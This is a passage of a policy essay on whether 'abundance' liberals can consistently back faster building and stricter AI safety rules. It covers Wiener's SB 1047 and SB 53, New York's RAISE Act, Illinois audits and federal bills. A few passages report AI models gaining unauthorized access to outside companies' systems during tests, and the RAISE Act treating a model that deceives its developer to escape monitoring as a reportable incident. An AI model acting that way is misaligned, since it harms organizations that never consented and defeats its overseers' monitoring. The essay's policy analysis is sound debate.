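Konczal also thinks that Klein and Thompson group too many different problems together. They compare the conditions attached to semiconductor grants under the CHIPS Act with the requirements that accumulate in local zoning. Konczal replies that officials negotiated each grant directly with the company, with some flexibility, and had awarded more than $32 billion by early January 2025. His other counterexample is a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress created it in 2010 to do work that at least five agencies had shared, and designed it to resist capture by the industry. It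 has returned more than $21 billion to consumers.

The bureau shows that a new regulator can be the kind of state capacity that abundance liberals say they want. Konczal's objection therefore counts against anyone who treats abundance as a reason to distrust rules in general, as Kevin Frazier does with his "strong presumption". It somewhat supports abundance liberals who want one competent office to oversee frontier AI.

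Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antimonopoly critic, focuses more on who might exploit the removal of procedures than on what those procedures protected. In her Washington Monthly review, *An Abundance of Ambiguity* (2025), she complains that Klein and Thompson move between very specific examples and a very broad spirit, with little in between. She can't tell whether they want zoning reform, which she calls "fairly small-bore and correct", or deregulation in general. She warns that financial interests could use this ambiguity to turn abundance into a program like Ronald Reagan's. She thinks monopoly and finance did far more than zoning to take opportunity away from cities like St. Louis, and that breaking the power of private equity, Google and Meta would lead to more innovation than any permitting reform.

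Others put the antimonopoly point more harshly. In Washington Monthly (2025), Paul Glastris and Nate Weisberg praise abundance liberals for challenging their own side but call them "almost completely silent" on the alliance between giant corporations and politicians who oppose government. The Open Markets Institute, which published a joint report with the Revolving Door Project, says abundance enables further consolidation of corporate power.

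Some abundance liberals have addressed monopoly, so the charge of silence is false of them. In *The Abundance Discourse Trap*, Resnikoff rejects the claim that abundance liberals have ignored consolidation among homebuilders, and finds Lina Khan's antitrust work at the Federal Trade Commission compatible with abundance. Teachout asked whether abundance had room for antimonopoly politics, and Wiener's antitrust bill, the BASED Act, shows that at least one abundance liberal has made room for it.

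### Demsas and Gyauch-Lewis

Jerusalem Demsas replied to Gyauch-Lewis in The Argument within the week. Only one sentence of her column, *Stop calling housing regulations “small-bore”*, is direct rebuttal. She says developers aren't having much trouble building data centers and "simply do not need a YIMBY-like movement ...". She adds that the bills core abundance groups are working on have nothing to do with data centers.

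Critics used to call abundance liberals stooges of property developers, and now they call them a front for data centers. Demsas suspects the real trouble is that such critics can't believe anyone would sincerely care about boring housing rules. To show why the rules matter, she cited a study by the economists Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber, who compared the asking prices of land in Los Angeles County before and after the owners had obtained permits to redevelop it. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average. They estimate that permitting accounts for a third of the gap between what a house there costs to build and what it sells for. Demsas also described growing up in homes that zoning reforms had made possible.

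This is a good answer to people who think zoning is trivial, but Gyauch-Lewis had not said that. In a reply titled *An Argument with The Argument*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) broadly agreed with abundance liberals on housing and readily accepted that many of them were sincere, but disagreed with them about what the movement had added to its housing agenda. Gyauch-Lewis answered both of Demsas's rebuttals with facts about projects and organizations.

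Gyauch-Lewis pointed out that local opponents had blocked or delayed data centers worth tens of billions of dollars. That weakens Demsas's claim about whether developers need help, since companies can build a great deal and still want fewer obstacles. But Gyauch-Lewis had also argued in The New Republic that the data center boom undermines abundance by proving that America can build. These arguments are in tension, because the more projects neighbors stop, the more the industry has to gain from an abundance movement, but the better the abundance account of vetoes looks.

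The dispute about legislation depends on what "core" means. Demsas's description fits the Niskanen Center. *Niskanen's abundance-related policy work* covers housing, state capacity, health care and immigration. Gyauch-Lewis offered two other organizations: Inclusive Abundance, because of its report, and the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow. The foundation's infrastructure director had told Congress that data centers shouldn't have to undergo environmental review. Testimony isn't a bill, so Demsas may still be strictly right. But the foundation appears on Inclusive Abundance's own list of abundance organizations, so she can't easily dismiss it as an outsider that critics have attached to the movement.

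Gyauch-Lewis overstated one point in the March reply by writing that Inclusive Abundance had "literally framed AI as more important to abundance policy than transit". The group had included AI and postponed transit, which may reflect a preference but isn't a ranking of their importance.

By the end, the two writers disagreed mostly about what abundance is. Demsas had described it in 2025 as a pro-growth democratic movement against corrupt processes, especially in local government, and urged moderates not to attach every cause to it. Gyauch-Lewis quoted this warning and replied that abundance was already such an "omnicause", and that "the housing purists are losing control of the coalition". Neither discussed AI safety rules.

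### Persons, organizations and a coalition

Much of this quarrel persists because the two sides make claims about different things. Claims about a person need evidence of what that person has said, voted for or done, while claims about an organization need evidence from its reports, testimony and bills. A coalition is looser than either, since its members may attend the same conference and share some opponents while wanting opposite things. Steven Teles, one of the movement's leading thinkers, describes six kinds of abundance in Niskanen Center's *Varieties of Abundance* (2025), from "Red Plenty" to "Dark Abundance". He thinks they share the aim of escaping artificial scarcity, and predicts that they will become more distinct.

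Inclusive Abundance's list describes a coalition of center-left groups and others, such as the Cato Institute, Americans for Prosperity and the Cicero Institute, that are libertarian or friendly to libertarian ideas. These latter groups are not abundance liberals, and they can oppose both building permits and AI safety rules without inconsistency.

Gyauch-Lewis often moves from particular people to abundance liberals in general. The New Republic essay opens with Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before she founded a group aligned with abundance. It then turns to Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with a monarchy or dictatorship, and whom Teles had placed at the movement's far-right edge. Gyauch-Lewis then tells "abundance liberals" that they must confront a "glaring contradiction" in their relationship with the AI industry. Bustos's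 lobbying is a fair reason to be suspicious of her group, but Yarvin's views are no evidence of what Klein thinks, let alone of what a Democratic legislator thinks about incident reporting.

The Revolving Door Project does the same more openly in *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025). The researcher Henry Burke anticipates that center-left supporters will distance themselves from unpleasant allies. He answers that the 2025 conference proves the "vast majority of abundance supporters" are comfortable sharing a movement and a stage with groups funded by technology billionaires and oil barons. The conference might show that about its speakers, but most people who liked the book didn't speak there.

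Aaron Regunberg, a critic on the left, was at first more careful. In The Nation, Regunberg (2025) distinguished the "earnest defenders" of abundance from big donors who, he argued, were using it to help Democratic leaders dismiss populism. That distinction had faded by December 2026, when Regunberg (2026) argued in *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* that the passage of President Trump's permitting bill had exposed abundance as "a right-wing enterprise". The bill's passage can show whom abundance helps, but it is poor evidence of liberal supporters' motives, because Trump could have signed the same bill whether they were sincere or cynical.

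Defenders also shift between organizations and individuals. When Gyauch-Lewis presented evidence about organizations, Demsas answered partly with her own career and childhood. Those are good evidence that she means what she says about housing, but Inclusive Abundance could still have put AI on its list for worse reasons. In *What Isn't Abundance?*, the writer Karpf separates the idea from its advocates better than most. He agrees with what he takes to be Klein and Thompson's argument, that government should set priorities, fund them and get out of its own way, but he blames the people behind the idea for wasting their opportunity.

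### The supporter of AI safety rules

The claim that abundance lifts rules for AI fits some organizations well, but it fits less well for abundance liberals who also support AI safety rules. In 2025, the Abundance Institute asked the federal government to seek a law that would override restrictive state AI rules. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to advise state legislatures on how such rules might harm competition. Wiener has written one of those state rules. He shares a coalition with the Abundance Institute and Ball but disagrees with both about AI, so belonging to the coalition doesn't settle what its members think about AI.

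The critics' own evidence also weakens the charge that he acted from bad motives. The AI Now Institute treats SB 1047 as a narrow requirement for documentation and review that large parts of the industry fought "with all their might". It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. A politician who wanted to please AI companies would be unlikely to choose that bill, let alone follow it with another.

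Gyauch-Lewis concedes in The New Republic that nothing inherent in abundance requires "AI boosterism". Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled that when someone asked him for the movement's line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute replied that this was nowhere near the status quo. Ahlman may be right about the movement, but an individual abundance liberal can still decline to go along with it, as Wiener did with SB 53.

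Some critics would still find such a law inadequate. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025) argue in *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* that AI as currently constructed enriches oligarchs, impoverishes workers and uses up energy. People who believe this will want much more than published safety plans. They disagree with Wiener about how much regulation AI needs, and they would resolve any tension in his views by adding rules, whereas accelerationists would remove rules.

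A narrower version of the charge, about which harms get a rule, does apply to him. The AI Now Institute complains that fear of human extinction has drawn attention away from the damage AI companies already do. It adds that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by the industry, which has brought governments and companies closer together. An abundance liberal who supports SB 53 and also wants to limit environmental lawsuits would protect the public against a rare catastrophe from an AI model while taking away one of the ways a poor neighborhood can fight the fumes from a data center next door. Gyauch-Lewis asks abundance liberals to explain why opposing a data center is "qualitatively different" from blocking apartments. The question is fair, and someone who couldn't answer it would be open to the charge of a double standard.

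Part of the answer depends on the difference between limits and procedures. Gyauch-Lewis lists air quality standards alongside community meetings and public-interest lawsuits as things abundance writers attack. But a standard limits pollution, while a lawsuit over a gap in an environmental study can delay a clean project as easily as a dirty one. An abundance liberal can therefore support strict enforcement of the limit and still want fewer lawsuits over paperwork. This reply fails if the reform also weakens the limit, or if officials don't enforce it and the neighbors' only recourse is to sue.

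Klein complains that liberals never repaired environmental laws that others had learned to exploit, and critics could turn that complaint against him. Left critics now say that AI companies have learned to use abundance. The AI Now Institute reports that in 2024 technology lobbyists and fossil fuel companies supported a federal permitting bill, arguing that American innovation needed the energy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safeguards, signed one such letter of support. Supporting both easier permitting and AI safeguards is not contradictory. But an abundance liberal who drafts a permitting bill without considering how the country's richest companies will use it is making the mistake that Klein found in the liberals who left NEPA alone.

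## The defense: why someone might want faster building and stricter AI rules

In a podcast interview that Soumoshree Mukherjee wrote up for The American Bazaar, Scott Wiener defends supporting both his housing laws and his AI laws by saying he regulates where there is too little regulation and pulls back where there is too much. He thinks housing has too much red tape and technology has far too few rules. This removes the appearance of contradiction, but Wiener still needs a reason for sorting the two this way, because a homeowner in Atherton could just as easily say that technology has too many rules and housing too few.

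People who support both causes offer three reasons. First, abundance liberals object to procedures whose burdens outweigh their benefits, and AI safety rules may be worth the burden. Second, new apartments mostly affect the neighbors, in ways a city can later correct, while frontier AI may do severe harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Third, abundance liberals want a capable government, and a competent AI regulator would be part of that.

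### People who hold both views

In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Wiener complained that California puts up "unnecessary obstacles just because". He called it humiliating that Texas and Florida, whose governments he considers climate deniers, produce more clean energy than California. He wants AI to cure diseases and also wants protection from its dangers, as he believes the great majority of people do.

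Alex Bores, a New York assembly member with a master's degree in computer science, takes a similar position. He sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in 2026. He discusses abundance, affordability and AI companies' attacks on him in the Center for New Liberalism's podcast episode *Abundance and AI FT. Alex Bores*. In Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, he said that most Americans want guardrails on AI, while some people on the right would "let it rip" and others on the left would like to undo the technology altogether. His plan includes independent safety testing of powerful models and mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents.

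Among the writers, Matthew Yglesias has said the most. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026), he recalls inviting the journalist Kelsey Piper onto his podcast in March 2021 to make the case for caring about AI safety. Derek Thompson didn't coin the phrase "abundance agenda" until January 2022, so Yglesias can't have taken up AI safety as an afterthought, to exempt one favored regulation from a philosophy he already held. Piper has since written about legal liability for AI in The Argument, Demsas's magazine.

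### Whether a rule is worth its cost

Yglesias's general view is that "what matters is whether the ideas are good." He gives the example of alcohol, which legislators could easily make more abundant but shouldn't, because it causes crime, car accidents and illness. Brink Lindsey cites both the view and the example in the Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what?* Lindsey similarly limits abundance to things that families and the economy badly need and that an identifiable bottleneck keeps scarce.

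Yglesias had already applied this thinking to AI in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024). He wrote that a completely unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He wanted people to stop sorting everyone into doomers and optimists, because someone can expect enormous benefits from a technology and still want rules for it.

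On this argument, an AI safety rule is justified if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the benefits it is expected to delay or destroy. Suppose a criminal could use an AI model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, a figure Dean Ball uses. A testing rule that lowered the chance of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $5 billion, enough to pay for fifty training runs at SB 1047's threshold of $100 million. But the tenth of a percentage point is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real number, and if the possible loss is large enough, almost any guess will justify almost any rule.

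This is a serious weakness, because every defender of a veto thinks the stakes are special. Opponents of nuclear power thought so, and they could also describe a catastrophe. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman accuses abundance writers of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. In his account, they claim that regulation is the problem and we have to get rid of a lot of it, then retreat to saying that a particular regulation may be worthwhile. If abundance liberals believe only that good rules are good, they agree with everybody, and Yglesias comes close to saying only that in his remark about alcohol.

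Abundance liberals hold a more distinctive view that rules tend to go wrong when outsiders can use them to delay a decision indefinitely. An abundance liberal who defends an AI rule therefore has to show both that the danger is great and that the rule doesn't allow this kind of delay. A terrible danger is a reason to accept a more burdensome rule if it works, but it doesn't make a badly designed rule effective.

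The benefits of AI may be special too. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that calling yourself pro-technology while wanting to pause AI will become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would raise growth rates tenfold or more, so stopping AI would eventually mean stopping nearly all progress. The essay compares a pause now to a pause on electricity in 1880. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that billions of people alive today stand to gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

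As Yglesias explains in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the basic thesis of people who support safety rules is that AI will improve in a transformative way and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. They share the first half with the accelerationists, so they have to accept that delay could mean giving up very large benefits.

However, the comparison with 1880 works much better against a pause than against regulation, because stopping electricity would have been a disaster and regulating the utilities wasn't. Speed and safety also may not conflict at all. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, quotes a paper arguing that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety, though the paper also recommends good safety measures along the way. The essay adds that the economist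 Chad Jones takes a different view of the trade-off when people care a lot about risk.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Apartments bring traffic, noise and shade to the streets around them. These problems are real, but they don't affect people in the next county, and a city that has misjudged the traffic can add a bus route or change a junction. A frontier AI model could harm people anywhere, including those who have never used one.

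This has already happened on a small scale. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during testing, and Google has revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May 2026. Those companies had not agreed to take part. LawAI also says today's models are not yet willing or able to do something like disable the power grid of the entire Northeast. The incidents are good evidence that AI can harm strangers, but weaker evidence of how bad that harm could get.

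Some severe harms would also be irreversible. A city that builds too few homes can build more later, although families who had to move away won't get back what they lost. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered virus, or recall an open-source model once thousands of people have copied it. This is a reason to wait and learn more before taking a step we can't undo. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, since delaying a cure can mean that people die whom it would have saved. Irreversibility therefore favors caution only if the possible catastrophe is much worse than the losses from delay, or if the delay is short.

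The distinction between local and distant harm also applies outside the AI debate. Klein already wants coal plants to get more study than solar arrays, and much of the harm from coal falls on people far away. An abundance liberal who asks for stricter rules on AI is making a similar distinction.

Even some libertarians make an exception for catastrophic AI risks. Ball, who fought SB 1047, writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and pricing. He also wants to deregulate the physical world well beyond permitting reform. Yet he supports state action against catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI. He is skeptical that AI itself will try to kill or enslave anyone.

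Ball gives four reasons. First, catastrophes are very bad. Second, defending the country against them is a large part of why we have a state. Third, if someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, would be bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, so it has little reason to spend money on preventing the last few trillion. Fourth, and he thinks this may be the most important reason, the national security agencies will certainly take an interest in models that can serve as weapons. If people who distrust the state don't define a limited role for it, he fears it will try to keep the best AI for itself.

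The third reason is that even someone who trusts markets might treat housing and AI differently because of liability. A developer whose crane falls on the house next door can usually pay for the house, directly or through an insurer, and the prospect of having to pay encourages care. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives AI companies less reason to prevent one.

*Ninety-five theses on AI*, published on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, argues that the best response to AI probably combines targeted regulation of AI with comprehensive deregulation of most other sectors. It adds that requiring safety tests and disclosures for training runs above $100 million is not a meaningful barrier to entry, because the computing power costs so much more. Someone who believes this sees AI rules and faster building as parts of the same program, rather than AI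 rules as a reluctant exception. If AI is about to make many inventions possible, old rules in other industries will block more than they used to, and a few rules on AI may become more important.

Other people reject the premise that AI is so unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should think of AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. If they are right, the case for holding back AI development is much weaker, but the case for reporting serious incidents is almost as strong, since normal technologies have serious incidents too.

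### A government that can do the job

Scott Wiener's campaign platform on AI, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, calls for a good deal of state capacity. It would restore the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the federal government, to advise every agency on AI, and pay its advisers enough to compete with AI companies for talent. It would also fund safety research publicly, so that officials don't have to rely on the companies to learn about the risks. The reasoning is the same as that of an abundance liberal who wants a transit agency to have its own engineers so that it doesn't have to depend on consultants.

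*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an essay in Yglesias's newsletter, offers fire safety as a precedent. House fires no longer seem a big national problem, partly because people used government to form fire departments and write building codes. This is a good example of government solving a problem by learning how to do something. But building codes add to the price of a home, so an abundance liberal who admires them has to ask whether each requirement is worth having.

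The obvious reply is that government may regulate AI no better than it has built high-speed rail. The economist John Cochrane makes a broader objection, which *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarizes for the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues from the history of earlier technologies that regulators are bad at predicting how a new one will affect society. This is a strong argument against rules based on forecasts about jobs or culture, but a weaker one against requiring a developer to test whether its current model can hack into a bank.

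Wiener's experience partly supports the skeptics. He told Frazier and colleagues that one of the most annoying parts of legislating is finding an agency to administer a law. Interest groups fight over which agency should do it, while the agencies say they don't want the job. SB 53 ended up with the state's Office of Emergency Services. When Rozenshtein asked how CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would avoid the fate of California's railway, Wiener said that the law gets a "foot in the door" and that several University of California campuses wanted to host the cluster, but admitted that the state still had to find the money.

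Anyone defending an AI regulator as an example of state capacity has to consider the agency that will actually exist. Lindsey's figures on electric car chargers show how little a generous appropriation can achieve, and a new AI office with a broad mandate and six employees would be a similar failure. Abundance liberals therefore have a reason to give a regulator new duties only as fast as it can hire people to carry them out. This is a problem if the danger from AI is growing faster than the government can recruit.

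Some people also fear a capable regulator more than an incompetent one. Ball wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies, because he expects the national security agencies to be all too effective once they take an interest. He and Wiener both want someone competent to check the most powerful models, but they disagree about whether that person should work for the state.

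### When "this case is different" is a good reason

An abundance liberal needs a way to tell a genuine exception from an excuse. The size of the danger isn't enough, since anyone can imagine a large one. Accepting that a danger is real also doesn't settle what to do about it. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Ball, notes that Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat, yet remains a prominent skeptic of regulation. Ball said a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

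The case for a rule is stronger when the evidence of harm doesn't come only from people who want the rule. The hacking incidents meet this test well, because the companies that disclosed them had good reason to wish they hadn't happened. A neighbor's prediction that new apartments will ruin the street usually doesn't meet it.

The rule should also reduce the harm that its supporters cite. If they would still want the rule after something else had removed the danger, the danger was not their reason. For instance, someone who supports an AI audit out of concern for safety would agree to drop it if a reliable automatic test did the same work for almost nothing.

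Most importantly, supporters should say in advance what would change their minds. Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could bet on. Yglesias replies that many of them have, but that their bets, such as buying Nvidia shares, are mostly on AI becoming powerful. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. Financial markets aren't a good test, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. But safety advocates could instead predict, for example, how often new models will break out of their test environments, and agree to relax a rule if that rate fell and stayed low.

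Nuclear power shows what this defense would commit abundance liberals to. Many of them want more reactors and reject the claim that nuclear accidents are too terrible for ordinary cost-benefit thinking. They can point to decades of operating experience, which frontier AI lacks, but early opponents of nuclear power could have pointed to the same lack. To be consistent, an abundance liberal should accept that some special caution about the first reactors was reasonable, that it should have eased as the safety record grew, and that AI rules should loosen in the same way if AI's record is good. An AI safety rule with a review date would fit this view better than a permanent one.

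### From disclosure to "we need to slow this down"

Wiener used to ask for much less than he does now. In an early interview for Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, he wanted "clear, consistent safety standards" for the developers of very large models and said these would help the companies too. He describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as mainly a transparency law. SB 53 doesn't tell companies how to make their models safe, and he confirmed to Frazier and Rozenshtein that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying it had none. He expected the embarrassment of admitting this to push companies to adopt one.

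He never thought disclosure was enough. The legislature passed SB 53 without the outside audits that had been in SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reports that he then predicted audits could return under the next governor. His congressional platform called for minimum safety standards, independent checks and steep fines, and would let courts halt development at a company that repeatedly and willfully broke the rules.

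By November 2026, Wiener wanted to slow AI down. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarizes two interviews, one he gave to MIT Technology Review within hours of his victory and one he gave later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just published a report that many people read as evidence of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, meaning that AI was contributing substantially to its own advancement. Wiener called the report "very concerning", and in the later interview he said, "We need to slow this down." He backed a strong federal regulator, testing, audits and a kill switch to shut a model down in an emergency.

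In early December, Wiener went further. He wants to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, if it is ever allowed at all, according to *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026). He also wants Congress to cap the computing power companies use for research, development and training, and to steer computing power toward consumer products and safety research.

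Some of these proposals expose him to the accelerationist charge more than others. A kill switch imposes little burden until someone uses it, and SB 1047 had already included a shutdown requirement. Testing and audits take time and money, though perhaps not much compared with training a frontier model. How much a federal regulator would resemble a permitting office depends on its legal powers.

The cap on computing power is much harder to reconcile with abundance. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its safety plan and carries on working, so Frazier's warning about paralysis seems exaggerated. But a cap would directly limit supply. It would restrict how much training companies may do, however safe their models are, just as a zoning limit restricts how many homes people may build on a piece of land, however good the homes are. The block on recursive self-improvement, as Lotz describes it, also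 has no deadline, and abundance liberals usually complain when a project has to wait for an approval that may never come.

In 2025, Wiener could tell accelerationists that his law would hardly slow anyone down, but he can't say that about a cap meant to slow companies down. He would have to show that the cap would reduce the danger, and that the danger is large enough to justify both the cost of compliance and the delay in whatever medicines and prosperity would otherwise arrive sooner. The essay about pausing electricity in 1880 was a weak objection to SB 53, but it is a fairly strong one to a cap.

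Wiener can fairly reply that the evidence changed. He asked for modest rules when the danger was mostly a forecast, and for stricter ones after a report persuaded him that it had begun. Someone who weighs the drawbacks of rules against the harms they prevent ought to do the same. A homeowner who objects first to traffic, then to shade and then to noise, by contrast, is probably looking for reasons to stop a building. But Wiener's reasoning should also let him loosen the rules if later evidence is reassuring, and he hasn't said what strong guardrails would be or who would decide that they were in place.

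Others who accept an exception for AI don't go as far. Bores's February plan, as Axios describes it, included independent testing but no limit on computing power. Ball supports action against catastrophic misuse and opposes pauses and bans on AI development, so he could accept that AI is a special case and still reject Wiener's cap.

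## Whether AI safety rules work like building permits or like product safety rules

Permitting requires government approval before anyone can build a project at a given place. Product safety regulation covers the hazards of things people make or sell, wherever they make them. By these definitions, every AI safety rule looks like product safety regulation, because a model doesn't occupy a site with neighbors and its developer can release it everywhere at once. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. In effect, these laws cover every major frontier developer in the world.

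But the definitions sort rules only by what they regulate, while abundance liberals object to what people can do with a permit process. A product rule could give people the same powers. American product law varies on this. A carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without government approval, though the government can later force a recall. A drug company must wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug before selling it. Abundance liberals can easily support AI rules like those for cars, but they have to do more to defend AI rules like those for drugs.

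Six features of a rule determine how much of the trouble in housing it could reproduce:

1. What the rule regulates. A rule about one site gives everyone who lives nearby a stake in the decision, and usually a hearing at which to speak.
2. Who can block the work. Each extra office or person whose consent a builder needs makes a refusal more likely.
3. Whether work must wait. A builder who can't start until somebody agrees still has to pay for the land and the loan.
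4. Whether the standard is paperwork or hazard. If approval depends on how thorough a document is, opponents can look for gaps in it, while a harmful project with good paperwork may pass.
5. Whether there is a deadline. Without one, an official can kill a project by never deciding.
6. Who can sue. If outsiders can, they may use the rule for purposes of their own.

These features cause most of their harm in combination. A long document is only a nuisance by itself, but it does more harm when an opponent can challenge it in court while the builder waits.

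### How housing approval and NEPA work

Cities approve housing in two ways. Under by-right approval, an official checks the plans against written rules, such as height limits, and must approve plans that comply. Under discretionary approval, a planning commission or city council also judges whether the building suits the neighborhood, and may refuse it, shrink it or attach conditions. California also exempts by-right approvals from CEQA.

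Discretionary approval has nearly every feature that abundance liberals dislike. Each decision concerns one site, several bodies can refuse, and construction can't begin until all of them agree. Almost anyone in the state can sue. Approval depends partly on paperwork and partly on taste. State law sets deadlines, including one year for an environmental impact report, but many developers agree to extensions because insisting on a deadline may bring a quick refusal.

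NEPA regulates federal agencies, and affects builders only when they need an agency's approval or money. The agency first checks whether the project belongs to a category it has already exempted. If it doesn't, the agency writes a fairly short environmental assessment, followed by a full environmental impact statement if the effects look significant. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones, so complying is almost entirely a matter of paperwork. In 2023 Congress gave agencies one year to finish an assessment and two years to finish a statement, but allowed extensions. Congress changed federal permitting again in December 2026.

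NEPA itself doesn't provide for the lawsuits that did so much to slow it down. Courts began hearing them in the early 1970s under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets people challenge federal decisions that harm them. So a law's text doesn't fully determine how it will work, and we should ask of each AI law whether outsiders could gain the same power to slow it down through lawsuits.

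### What the state laws require

SB 1047 came closest to regulating the work itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed its last votes on August 28 and 29, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California’s SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024) quotes the digest of the final version, which would have required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The bill would also have required audits and tests, and banned the release of a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours.

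However, no official had to approve the protocol or the test results. The developer only had to take its own precautions first, as a carmaker has to install seat belts before selling a car. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or impose a fine. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

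SB 53 dropped the duties before training and the ban on unreasonable risk, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its approach "very light-touch". According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer must publish a safety framework and a transparency report about each new model. The developer may publish the report on the day it releases the model. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 puts at up to $1 million. Employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

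California's *SB 53* has slightly more force than its reputation suggests, because the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promises not to release a model above some level of risk, the company has to either hold such a model back or publish a changed framework and explain the change.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter and moved toward SB 53. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.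 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

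Illinois went further by requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and that it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The annual audits begin a year later. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, and a summary and a redacted report appear within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor can embarrass a company and give evidence to the attorney general, but can't stop the company from releasing a model.

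All three enacted laws reserve their main duties for very large companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the shared thresholds as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The fines alone are therefore unlikely to paralyze these companies, but they may also be too small to deter violations.

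### What Congress has proposed

The federal proposals became much stricter during 2026. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and let a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release. By December the leading bills would let the government stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

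The FRONTIER Act is the lightest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, says that this first version would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model, even for use inside the company, and would have licensed private organizations to verify developers' claims. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer meets the standard for managing risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Klein wants a similar standard in environmental law. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues say the new version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally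 joined it.

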